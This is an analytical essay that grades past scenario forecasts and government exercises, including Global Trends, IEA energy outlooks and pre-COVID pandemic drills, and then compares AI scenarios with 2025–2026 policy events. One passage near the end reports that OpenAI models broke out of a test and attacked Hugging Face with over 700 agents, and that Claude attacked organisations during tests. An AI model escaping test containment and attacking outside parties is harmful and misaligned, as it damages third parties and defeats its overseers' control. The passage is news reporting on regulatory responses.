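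The experts were less satisfied when the researchers asked them to look back. Bacon reports that they found several faulty links among the if-then rules and thought that writing scenarios had distorted their own views. They also explained the gaps between scenario and reality with the excuses forecasters usually offer. In Tetlock's earlier research, the common ones were that the prediction had nearly come true, that it would still come true later, or that an outside shock had spoiled it. Publishing the scenarios in advance kept the group from misremembering what they had written but did not prevent these excuses.

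Experts who blame a shock for a failed forecast may sometimes be right. *When Forecasts Fail*, a statistical study of more than 15,000 Reuters stories about Israelis and Palestinians, describes shocks that change which causes matter, how long their effects last or how many parties are involved. If such shocks are common, some episodes may be unpredictable even in retrospect. But the experts should still be able to name the shock and say which rule it broke. The if-then model made that possible by putting each rule on its own line, whereas readers may not notice a rule inside a well-told story.

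### The Global Trends reports

From 1997 to 2021 the US National Intelligence Council published seven editions of Global Trends, a report written mainly for presidential administrations. Each edition looked about fifteen to twenty years ahead, and most included alternative scenarios. The series is the closest thing there is to a long run of scenario sets from one institution.

In 2012 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock assessed the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports in *Foreign Policy*. They thought the council was attempting something extremely hard and should test whether it could do better. The Washington Times (2012) interviewed both men and listed some of the misses. The 1997 edition, which looked ahead to 2010, didn't foresee the Asian financial crisis that began the same year or the global crisis of 2008. It predicted that the erosion of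 central authority in Russia would not be easily reversed, three years before Putin became president. It also expected North Korea to be transformed within fifteen years, removing the military tension on the peninsula.

*Global Trends 2015*, published months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, expected terrorists to keep attacking American military and diplomatic sites abroad. It did not mention al-Qaeda or an attack on American soil. It also predicted that economic growth would return to the high rates of the 1960s.

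Horowitz thought the council had noticed the right trend in terrorism but lacked the imagination to see where it could lead. He thought the reports' most common fault was projecting the conventional wisdom of the day into the future. Russia looked weak in 1997 and the world economy was booming around 2000, so the analysts projected both conditions forward. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council when 2015 arrived, also found too much straight-line projection in the 2015 edition, but thought it had done pretty well overall.

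Both verdicts are selective. The newspaper's list of misses is as poor a sample as Shell's list of successes, and the former chairman is not a neutral judge. Nobody seems to have extracted every claim from the seven editions and scored them against a baseline. At *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, a 2022 event held by the journal *Political Science Quarterly*, James Wirtz and Roger George presented a review of the 2025 edition and observed that intelligence scholars and practitioners had spent relatively little time studying what makes such estimates succeed or fail.

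Vague wording would make grading hard. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by an American grant-maker, describes the same problem. The phrase "not easily reversed" in the 1997 edition is a good example. Putin rebuilt central authority, but a defender of that edition could say this was not easy, since it took a war in Chechnya and a decade of high oil prices.

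Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the council to assign explicit, testable probabilities to possible futures, and to run experiments to test whether this made its judgements more accurate. They argued that for a government that routinely makes multibillion-dollar decisions, even a small gain in accuracy would justify spending millions.

Jon Western, a scholar of international relations, was unconvinced. In *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…*, a 2012 post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, he pointed out that officials may act on a forecast and so make it wrong. He also worried that better numbers could give officials an unfounded sense of precision, and doubted that officials got much from the reports anyway. He still wanted to keep the reports because writing them forces analysts to state their assumptions, and he suspected that readers learn more from them about the present than the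 future. That suspicion agrees with Horowitz's criticism, though Western drew a different lesson from it.

The National Intelligence Council's analysts knew the difficulty, and described *Global Trends* as "necessarily more speculative than most intelligence assessments". But the experiments that Horowitz and Tetlock proposed did not change normal practice much. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Geopolitical Forecasting: How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*, still found that the government relied on expert analysis, scenario exercises and war games, and that its forecasting was underdeveloped.

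The series then ended for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that the group behind the reports had neglected its purpose and pushed a partisan agenda, and that the draft of the next edition broke professional standards. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told the *New York Times* that the report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Judging between these conflicting accounts would require the unpublished draft.

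The loss matters to anyone testing foresight mainly because it reduces the sample size, and several sets of scenarios from the same authors are better evidence than one. Even the seven published editions are hard to use for such tests because they did not specify what they excluded.

### Energy scenarios and the policies they assume

Energy scenarios avoid vague wording because they are mostly numbers. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments, publishes new ones every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Early in 2025, Lopez and colleagues compared these scenarios with what happened between 1993 and 2022. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* (2025) interpreted their data for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

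The IEA's outlook scenarios follow from current policy, while its normative scenarios show how the world could reach a goal such as the Paris Agreement's limits on warming. The outlook scenarios predicted total energy demand well. But demand rose in almost a straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic, so extending the past trend would have worked well too. The normative scenarios had demand levelling off from about 2020, but it kept rising.

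Coal was harder to predict. The 2006 to 2008 editions projected an enormous increase in electricity from coal, and the 2010 edition cut the projection substantially. Annual revision is useful to governments, but it makes it harder to say whether the IEA was right or wrong, because its defenders and critics can each cite the edition that suits them.

The normative scenarios erred in opposite directions on solar and nuclear power. Each year's new solar capacity far exceeded the amount in the scenarios, while nuclear generation was lower than in every normative scenario published since 2010. Pielke charts both gaps without giving figures for their size, but world energy statistics give a rough idea. The world added about 17 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and around 200 in 2022. Nuclear plants produced about 2,600 terawatt-hours in 2010 and slightly less in 2022, although the scenarios showed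 rapid growth.

A normative scenario is a conditional claim, roughly that if governments adopt certain policies, certain amounts of solar and nuclear power will follow. When governments don't adopt the policies and the power doesn't follow, as largely happened with nuclear, the outcome doesn't test the scenario's reasoning. The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 also changed policy in ways that no energy model includes. By May 2012 none of Japan's reactors was running. Germany's government had extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, but within months of the accident it decided to close them all.

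Solar grew much faster than the IEA projected even in scenarios that assumed strong climate policy, so an assumption of weak policy can't explain the error. Most likely, the IEA's modellers underestimated how quickly the cost of panels would fall. Policy probably contributed to that fall, since German subsidies created a large early market and China supported the factories that then made panels cheap. If so, the modellers missed how much this kind of policy would lower costs, which is a mistake about how policy works that the nuclear result can't reveal.

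Pielke left open whether policy, technology, economics or the scenarios themselves caused the gaps, and called for research on the question. Researchers could rerun the old models with the policies governments adopted. Any error that remained would come from the model, and the error that disappeared would have come from wrong assumptions about policy. Pielke also objected to the normative scenarios because he would prefer the world to aim for abundant energy instead of flat demand, but outcomes can't settle that disagreement about goals.

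### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of evaluators grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but that about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener foresaw home computers and pocket telephones, but also expected programmed dreams and artificial moons that would light large areas at night.

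If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80 per cent, about 80 of the hundred should have come true, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident outside computing. Albright attributed their success in computing to steady falls in the cost of components and steady gains in their performance, which let a forecaster work out roughly when a product would become affordable. Other fields had no such trends. The finding is narrower than the common view that technology is predictable and society isn't, because most of the technology on the list wasn't predictable either.

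The list contains no laws or institutions, so Albright's figures don't directly measure social foresight. One item suggests why such foresight matters. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. An American test in 1962 had already shown that the technology could dig, leaving a crater almost 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert. But fallout and public opposition made the idea unacceptable, the United States ended its programme in 1977, and no country was using the method by 2000. In 1967, engineers could have judged whether the method would work, but not whether governments would permit it.

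The social scenarios elsewhere in the book have held up less well than the predictions about computers. The "surprise-free" world of 2000 still contained the Soviet Union. Kahn and Wiener also sketched a leisure-oriented society in which people worked about 1,100 hours a year, whereas American workers averaged about 1,800 in 2000. They didn't call these scenarios "very likely," as they did the items on their list, so the comparison is rough.

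### Two exercises that described rules

Two later exercises considered both new technology and the rules that might govern it. In 2001 a group advising the European Commission published four scenarios of "ambient intelligence" in 2010, meaning computers that are built into everyday surroundings and recognise and respond to people. The scenarios follow characters such as Maria, a business traveller, and Carmen, who shares a car into town. In 2016 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published five scenarios in *Cybersecurity Futures 2020*. The center's faculty director, Steven Weber, had been one of the fourteen scholars in the Israeli-Palestinian group.

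The table shows scores for seven statements about rules, governments and markets from the two exercises. As with the Rockefeller scenarios, one judge who knew the outcomes chose the statements and scored them. Neither the selection nor the scores come from a published study.

| Exercise | Statement | What happened by the stated year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient intelligence | A city automatically charges cars that enter a central ring | London did from 2003 and Stockholm from 2006 | Full |
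| Ambient intelligence | When pollution rises, a city-wide system lowers the top speed of every vehicle | Some cities lowered speed limits, but drivers had to obey them | Partial |
| Ambient intelligence | A traveller walks through immigration without stopping while a device on her wrist identifies her | Several airports had automated gates, where travellers stopped | Partial |
| Cybersecurity | Unclear jurisdiction hampers governments in most digital crime cases | Cross-border cases stayed slow, though a US law of 2018 settled part of the question | Partial |
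| Cybersecurity | Countries grow wary of integrating one another's technologies and standards | The United States, Australia and Britain restricted the Chinese firm Huawei | Full |
| Cybersecurity | The advertising model of the big internet companies collapses | Google's advertising revenue more than doubled from 2015 to 2020 | None |
| Cybersecurity | California leads the way with a "smart" system for managing water | No such system made California a model, but in 2018 it passed an early law on the security of connected devices | None |

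Both full matches extended something that already existed. Singapore had deducted road tolls electronically since 1998, and a US congressional committee had warned against Huawei in 2012. A baseline forecast that some governments' existing practices would spread would have gotten both right. It would not have predicted the collapse of internet advertising, the boldest of the seven claims, which turned out to be wrong.

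Where the ambient intelligence scenarios were only partly right, it was because the technology arrived sooner than permission to use it. The advisers imagined that once devices could identify a traveller or slow a car, the authorities would let them do so. In practice, border agencies still made travellers go through a gate, and drivers kept control of the accelerator. From 2022 the EU required new types of car to carry a system that warns drivers who exceed the limit or slows the car, but drivers can override it and no city controls it.

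The same group did foresee that control would become an issue. It recommended that ordinary people be able to control ambient intelligence and have the off switch within reach, but the scenarios leave out the disputes that such a principle would cause. In 2009, for example, the European Commission had to issue guidance on privacy for the radio tags that shops attach to goods, which Carmen's shopping depends on.

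The Berkeley set has a larger gap. None of its five scenarios centers on a general law about personal data, although most of them are about people losing control of theirs. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, the month the scenarios came out, and it applied from May 2018. By 2020 companies around the world had changed how they handled personal data because of it, and California had its own privacy law. The scenario writers needed no special insight to foresee the European law, because its text and starting date were already public.

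## Exercises held before real crises, and whether they were used

Governments also rehearse scenarios in exercises where officials spend a few hours or days responding to an invented emergency with the laws, plans and supplies they already have. The organisers choose the emergency, so any resemblance to a later crisis mostly reflects their choice. What the players learn about their own arrangements is more informative, because the organisers did not script it. Several exercises simulated a pandemic in the four years before COVID-19, and official records describe what the players found and what their governments did about it.

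### Exercise Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

In October 2016 Public Health England, then the national health protection agency, ran a three-day influenza exercise called Cygnus for the Department of Health. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) gives the fullest account. Hallett, a former judge, chairs the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 and could compel officials to hand over documents. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved nations, the health service, six prisons and eight of the local forums that coordinate emergency services and councils. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants worked through four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

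The Exercise Cygnus report drew 22 detailed lessons. It concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic, and that hospitals, care services and mortuaries could not expand fast enough. It also raised the question of how much support the care system would need if hospitals freed beds by moving patients into care homes. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many of them untested.

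Ministers discussed pandemic flu at a committee meeting in February 2017, but according to Hallett nobody mentioned the main conclusion. They did ask officials to consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of slowing an infection. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left all three out of its work plan. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019. It next met on 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan.

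The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took priority over the programme, which was two years behind schedule by 2019. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight of the 22 recommendations, including fit-testing of protective equipment, were still incomplete in Scotland when COVID-19 arrived.

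Officials drew on the board's draft emergency bill when they wrote the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. Drafting a bill takes a few lawyers a few months, while spare beds and care workers cost money every year. This difference probably explains much of what got done. But the follow-up could also mislead. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board had reassured him because it seemed to mean that everything was in hand.

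Hallett concluded that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy was for influenza and paid too little attention to prevention. Cygnus opened in the seventh week of its imagined pandemic, so its players never had to try to stop the virus early. No exercise in any of the four nations rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

British officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak as well as flu. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, Exercise Alice imagined that MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease then found mainly in the Middle East and South Korea, had reached England and grown from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The players discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, whether isolation should be compulsory, and whether to isolate people in hotels.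 The exercise ended with a list of 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation.

The Department of Health never assigned the 12 actions from Exercise Alice to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but never wrote the briefing on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. Alice simulated dozens of cases, so carrying out all 12 actions would not have produced a national testing system. Still, officials made less use of Alice, which had the right kind of virus, than of the exercise with the wrong kind, which suggests that a better guess about the disease would not have helped much.

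### Crimson Contagion and the unclear chain of command

From 13 to 16 August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran an exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organisations. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a fictional outbreak in which tourists fall ill in China with a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and fly home, and the virus first appears in the United States in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days later in the scenario, when forecasts were for 110 million American illnesses and 586,000 deaths.

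HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, and the official in charge signed the covering letter to the final version on 9 December. Nobody had publicly reported a case of COVID-19 by then, so hindsight can hardly have shaped the findings. The table compares the main findings with the events of 2020.

| What the players found in August 2019 | What happened in 2020 |
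|---|---|
| HHS was supposed to lead but could not give tasks to other departments or pay them | The White House put Vice President Pence in charge in February and the disaster agency FEMA in the lead in March |
| Nobody was sure that the main disaster-relief law covered a pandemic | President Trump declared an emergency under that law on 13 March, and later a major disaster in every state |
| HHS would need more than $10 billion at once and did not have it | Congress provided $8.3 billion in early March, over six weeks after the first confirmed American case |
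| The country could not make or import enough masks, needles and syringes | Hospitals ran short of masks, and states bid against one another for supplies |
| Nobody was sure how the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies produce medical goods | Trump invoked the Act on 18 March and first ordered a company to make ventilators nine days later |

These matches are close, but they concern faults in existing laws and supply chains that anyone could have examined beforehand. *Public Health Preparedness*, a statement by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that they had found deficiencies for over a decade in HHS's handling of emergencies, including swine flu, Ebola and Zika. Someone who had read the earlier audits could have written some of the left-hand column without a game. The exercise findings are therefore weak evidence of foresight, though they did identify problems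 worth fixing.

HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. The White House pointed to a September 2019 executive order on influenza vaccines, which would have helped only against influenza. But the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case five months after the exercise, and only Congress could have given HHS new powers. British officials had more than three years after Cygnus, so their record is the better test of whether governments act on what they learn.

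An exercise can also help by preparing the people who take part. Dozens of Connecticut health department staff took part in Crimson Contagion, and Government Technology reported that many of them later led the state's response to COVID-19. The practice may well have made them quicker. Nobody seems to have compared the 12 participating states with the other 38, and since HHS did not choose the states at random, a difference would be hard to interpret.

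### Event 201 and the fictional coronavirus

On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted a pandemic exercise in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. According to Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*, 15 leaders from government, business, public health and civil society served on an emergency board that dealt with medical supplies, trade and travel, the economy, and communication. One of them was George Gao, then head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention.

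The fictional disease was a new coronavirus that passed from bats to pigs to people. In the scenario, according to Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model*, it killed 65 million people within 18 months, and no vaccine could be ready in the first year. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the real pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. Britain approved a vaccine less than a year after China reported the first cases.

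Choosing a coronavirus required no special insight, because coronaviruses had already caused SARS and MERS, and the WHO had listed both diseases as research priorities in 2017 and 2018. In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (January 2020), the organisers said they had made no prediction and that their model's inputs did not resemble the new virus. The disclaimer is convincing, and it weakens the case for praising the match as well as the case for being suspicious of it.

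The game's treatment of travel is more relevant to governance. In the scenario, governments banned travel and crippled the tourist trade, according to ContagionLive's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*. The hosts thought this was a mistake. One of the seven recommendations that Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) published with its partners called on countries and transport companies to keep travel and trade going. Almost every government restricted travel in 2020, so the scenario got this response right. The advice is less clearly right, since Hallett found that early travel restrictions, combined with rapid testing and quarantine, had effectively limited the spread of the virus in Taiwan.

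Event 201's recommendations came out on 17 January 2020, six days before the Wuhan lockdown. No government could have acted on them in time, so the exercise can't show whether governments use such advice.

### Responses that nobody rehearsed

The players in these exercises were better at finding shortages and unclear authority than at foreseeing what governments and the public would do. Lock Step had described empty shops and offices ten years before the British order of 23 March 2020 to stay at home, and in 2017 ministers had raised the idea of people staying at home, so Hallett overstates a little in calling the order "hitherto unimaginable". But officials had not turned the idea into a plan, so during the emergency they had to work out the rules and the support for people who couldn't work.

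The players in Crimson Contagion rehearsed closing schools but misjudged what their own governments would do. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week. State officials, thinking of children who depended on school meals, became less willing to follow federal advice to keep schools shut unless emergency money had been approved. In March 2020, Ohio's governor ordered all schools in the state to close a day before Trump declared the national emergency, and most other states followed within days.

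One explanation is that the players faced the drawbacks of closing schools but none of the political pressure to close them. In Green's role-plays, each player faced someone who wanted something different, whereas state officials in Crimson Contagion faced no frightened parents, teachers' unions or neighbouring governors who had already closed their schools. HHS seems to have noticed the gap, since it recommended that future exercises examine the politics of managing a pandemic.

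People also changed their behaviour without waiting for orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare visits to American businesses on either side of boundaries where restrictions differed. Visits fell by about 60 per cent in the spring of 2020, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall.

Forecasters outside government missed this too. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post that uses the pandemic as a lesson for forecasting AI, describes how its author overestimated the difference between countries with and without lockdowns. The mistake was to forecast crowded hospitals but assume that people would keep eating in restaurants. A reader called this "sleepwalk bias", the habit of underestimating how much people react to a danger they can see.

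The author thought that writing out a detailed scenario might have made the error obvious. It might have, but Crimson Contagion had one. Its organisers worked out the course of the epidemic in advance, and the players represented agencies, hospitals and companies. If no one plays the public, people in the game will behave however the organisers assumed they would.

### The monkeypox coincidence

In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, held an online exercise with the Munich Security Conference for 19 senior officials and experts. In its scenario, terrorists release an engineered strain of monkeypox in the fictional country of Brinia on 15 May 2022, and by the end of 2023 more than 3 billion people have caught it and about 270 million have died. On 7 May 2022 British health officials reported a real case of monkeypox, now called mpox, in a traveller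 from Nigeria, and within weeks other countries had found outbreaks. Some people online took the similarity as proof of a plot.

The organisers had picked a disease that was already causing concern. Monkeypox had been spreading in Nigeria since 2017, and travellers had carried it to Britain and elsewhere. They matched the month by luck, but such a match becomes likely when many people hold exercises. If the designers of 40 exercises each chose a disease that causes a newsworthy international outbreak about once in five years, and each set their story in a particular future month, a single designer would have a 1 in 60 chance of matching the month. The chance that at least one of the 40 would do so is about 49 per cent, or about 87 per cent if a month either side also counts. The five years and the 40 are guesses, but any plausible figures make the coincidence far less remarkable than it looks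 when someone mentions only the exercise that matched.

Even a match in date and disease would not be evidence of foresight about governance, because the organisers didn't base either on ideas about how governments behave. Those ideas appear in the rest of the story, where one country closes public gatherings and requires masks while another stays open and suffers far more.

The real outbreak in 2022 was very different. The virus spread mainly through sexual contact between men, and killed about 140 of the roughly 87,000 people with confirmed infections in the first year. Health services offered vaccines developed against smallpox, and many of the men at risk chose to have fewer partners. The WHO's director-general declared an international emergency in July, although his expert committee had not agreed on whether to do so.

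The exercise also led to a recommendation that the WHO adopt graded alerts, and in 2024 governments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", to the international health rules. The exercise may not have prompted this change, because the WHO's emergency committee had suggested an intermediate level in January 2020, more than a year before the exercise.

### A warning that the decision-makers heard themselves

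British ministers could say that nobody had told them the main conclusion of Cygnus, but American leaders could not say the same about Sigma II, a war game that the Joint Chiefs of Staff held at the Pentagon in September 1964. It explored what would happen if the United States bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force.

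In the game, North Vietnam kept supporting the war in the South despite the bombing, and the American side committed more forces. The organisers doubted that bombing would end the insurgency quickly, partly because North Vietnam was mostly agricultural and had little industry to lose. George Ball, the second most senior official in the State Department, cited the game in a memorandum against escalation that October. President Johnson nevertheless began sustained bombing in March 1965. The bombing went on for more than three years, and by its end over 500,000 American troops were in Vietnam.

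Sigma II was right, but it is only modest evidence of foresight because it was a single run and intelligence analysts who hadn't played any game had similar doubts. It is better evidence that a correct warning can reach the right people in time and still have no effect. LeMay complained that the rules had restricted the bombing too much, and players who dislike a result can nearly always blame the rules. Officials who thought losing South Vietnam would be intolerable also saw no acceptable alternative.

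### What evaluations find

*Looking back on looking forward* (2009), which RAND researchers wrote for the European Environment Agency, reviewed 52 studies of scenario use more broadly and found a similar problem. There was little compelling evidence for the benefits that people often claim for scenarios. Only one of the studies measured whether organisations that used scenarios performed better. It found higher profits among users in British water supply and IT consulting, but profitable firms may have more money to spend on planning.

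The review also cites work suggesting that managers may reject scenarios about threats they see no workable response to, which fits Johnson's advisers well. Government exercises face further obstacles because a public problem belongs to several departments with different aims, none of which has to act on the result, whereas a company's scenario team usually has one client.

Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro reached similar conclusions in a 2009 article on scenario planning in public policy. They found that scenarios were mostly used indirectly, helping officials recognise and describe a problem early but seldom helping them choose between policies. They too found the evidence thin and the barriers between departments hard to overcome. The two evaluations are not independent, because Volkery managed the agency's review and Ribeiro led the group that published it.

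Indirect use may be valuable, but the claim that scenarios "raise awareness" is too vague to disprove. Even if a minister understands an issue slightly better after a workshop, nobody can easily say what she would have decided without it.

The COVID-19 inquiry is newer and has much better evidence, since Hallett's team collected more than 18,000 relevant documents and took sworn testimony. She found that governments had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which became "an end in themselves". Her sample has its own bias, because people hold inquiries after disasters and usually have nothing to investigate when an exercise leads to a repair that works.

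Hallett's report includes one exercise that was followed by action. In March 2015 English hospitals rehearsed the arrival of several Ebola patients at once and found serious difficulties. Shortly afterwards the health service set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which included four new treatment centres with two beds each. Hallett considers the programme a notable success for small outbreaks. The changes were modest, and one organisation could make them.

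### Finding the broken rule and repairing it

These cases suggest that an exercise's usefulness is better judged by whether it showed where existing rules would fail, and whether anyone then fixed them, than by whether the imagined crisis happened. In a game about the grid blackout, for example, the players might discover that the energy regulator cannot order a shutdown at night without a minister's signature. A tester would then look for a dated law or instruction that gave the regulator that power, whether or not the blackout ever happened.

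The first half of the test doesn't need players. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and checked whether they gave an answer in 15 imagined cases. Each kind of case had three versions. The AI system helps a person with a task in the mildest version, carries out the task for them in the next, and acts with little supervision in the most extreme. For an answer to count, the documents had to name someone with the authority to decide, the criteria for deciding and a procedure that an affected person could follow. A good score on one requirement could not make up for a missing one.

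Of the 75 combinations of university and case, 55 had no clear answer. The documents gave a clear answer in 16 of the 25 mildest cases, four of the middle ones and none of the most extreme. In 50 cases the documents mentioned someone responsible, but only in general terms, without enough criteria or process for a decision. HHS had the same problem in Crimson Contagion, where it was officially in charge but had no means of leading. Poudyal read only public documents, so university staff may know what to do in cases where the rules don't say. He also scored everything alone, but another researcher could check the scores because he fixed the documents and scoring rules before he began.

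His stepwise method would also help with the problem of planning for the wrong pandemic. Hallett complained that officials rarely asked "what if" questions. Without predicting which disease would come, they could have tested the same plan against a flu that spreads slowly, then a virus with no drugs or vaccine, then one that people pass on before they feel ill, and noted where the plan lacked instructions.

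It is harder to tell whether an exercise led to a fix than whether it found a fault. A rule may change for reasons unrelated to the exercise, as the international alert system probably did. Officials also need time to make changes, and they had it after Cygnus but not after Crimson Contagion. Some exercises test a strategy instead of a rule. Sigma II revealed no American law that needed fixing, so the equivalent question is whether anyone changed the plan to bomb.

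Anyone testing whether exercises were used also needs to see the records. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to carry out much of any pandemic plan, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and learned of Alice two years later. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Hallett wants governments to publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six, and to keep both in an online archive open to everyone involved in emergency planning.

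## AI scenarios compared with the policy record of 2025 and 2026

Nobody could grade the pandemic exercises until a pandemic came, but AI scenarios can now be compared with events as they happen. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and dates nearly every step up to the end of 2027. Since its publication, governments have begun to act on AI much faster than before. Any grade given in early December 2026 is provisional, but a tester can still set the scoring rules for the later claims before anyone knows the outcomes, which is no longer possible for Lock Step or Kuchins's Russia scenarios.

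### What governments and companies did

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and AI agents. It can now evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The same summer the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

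The European Commission had a case to look into in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 700 agents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler examines for lawyers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall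 over specific incidents before.

The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations may open in December or January, but the Commission says it has only sent requests so far. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* already announces an investigation, so a tester who relied on headlines would wrongly record one as open.

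The Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments to laws. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Some companies had also stopped work on their own initiative. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned release of a new model after safety tests.

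The binding American rules came from the states. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary, describes a Californian law that has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation to fill what it called a gap in federal oversight.

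Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by early December but had three serious bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. Democrats won both houses in November's midterm elections, so the next Congress will probably take the bills further, though Trump could veto them.

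The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. On 16 November the department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly helped supply China with restricted chips, along with six others.

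At a summit in September, China and the United States also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Nobody had yet said what counts as an incident or who would answer the call, according to an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that at the same meeting Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi asked for closer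 coordination.

### Export controls, forecast in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, owes much of his reputation to *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the writer Scott Alexander said that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some of his errors. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but his list is useful because it includes the 2021 post's clearest claim about a government.

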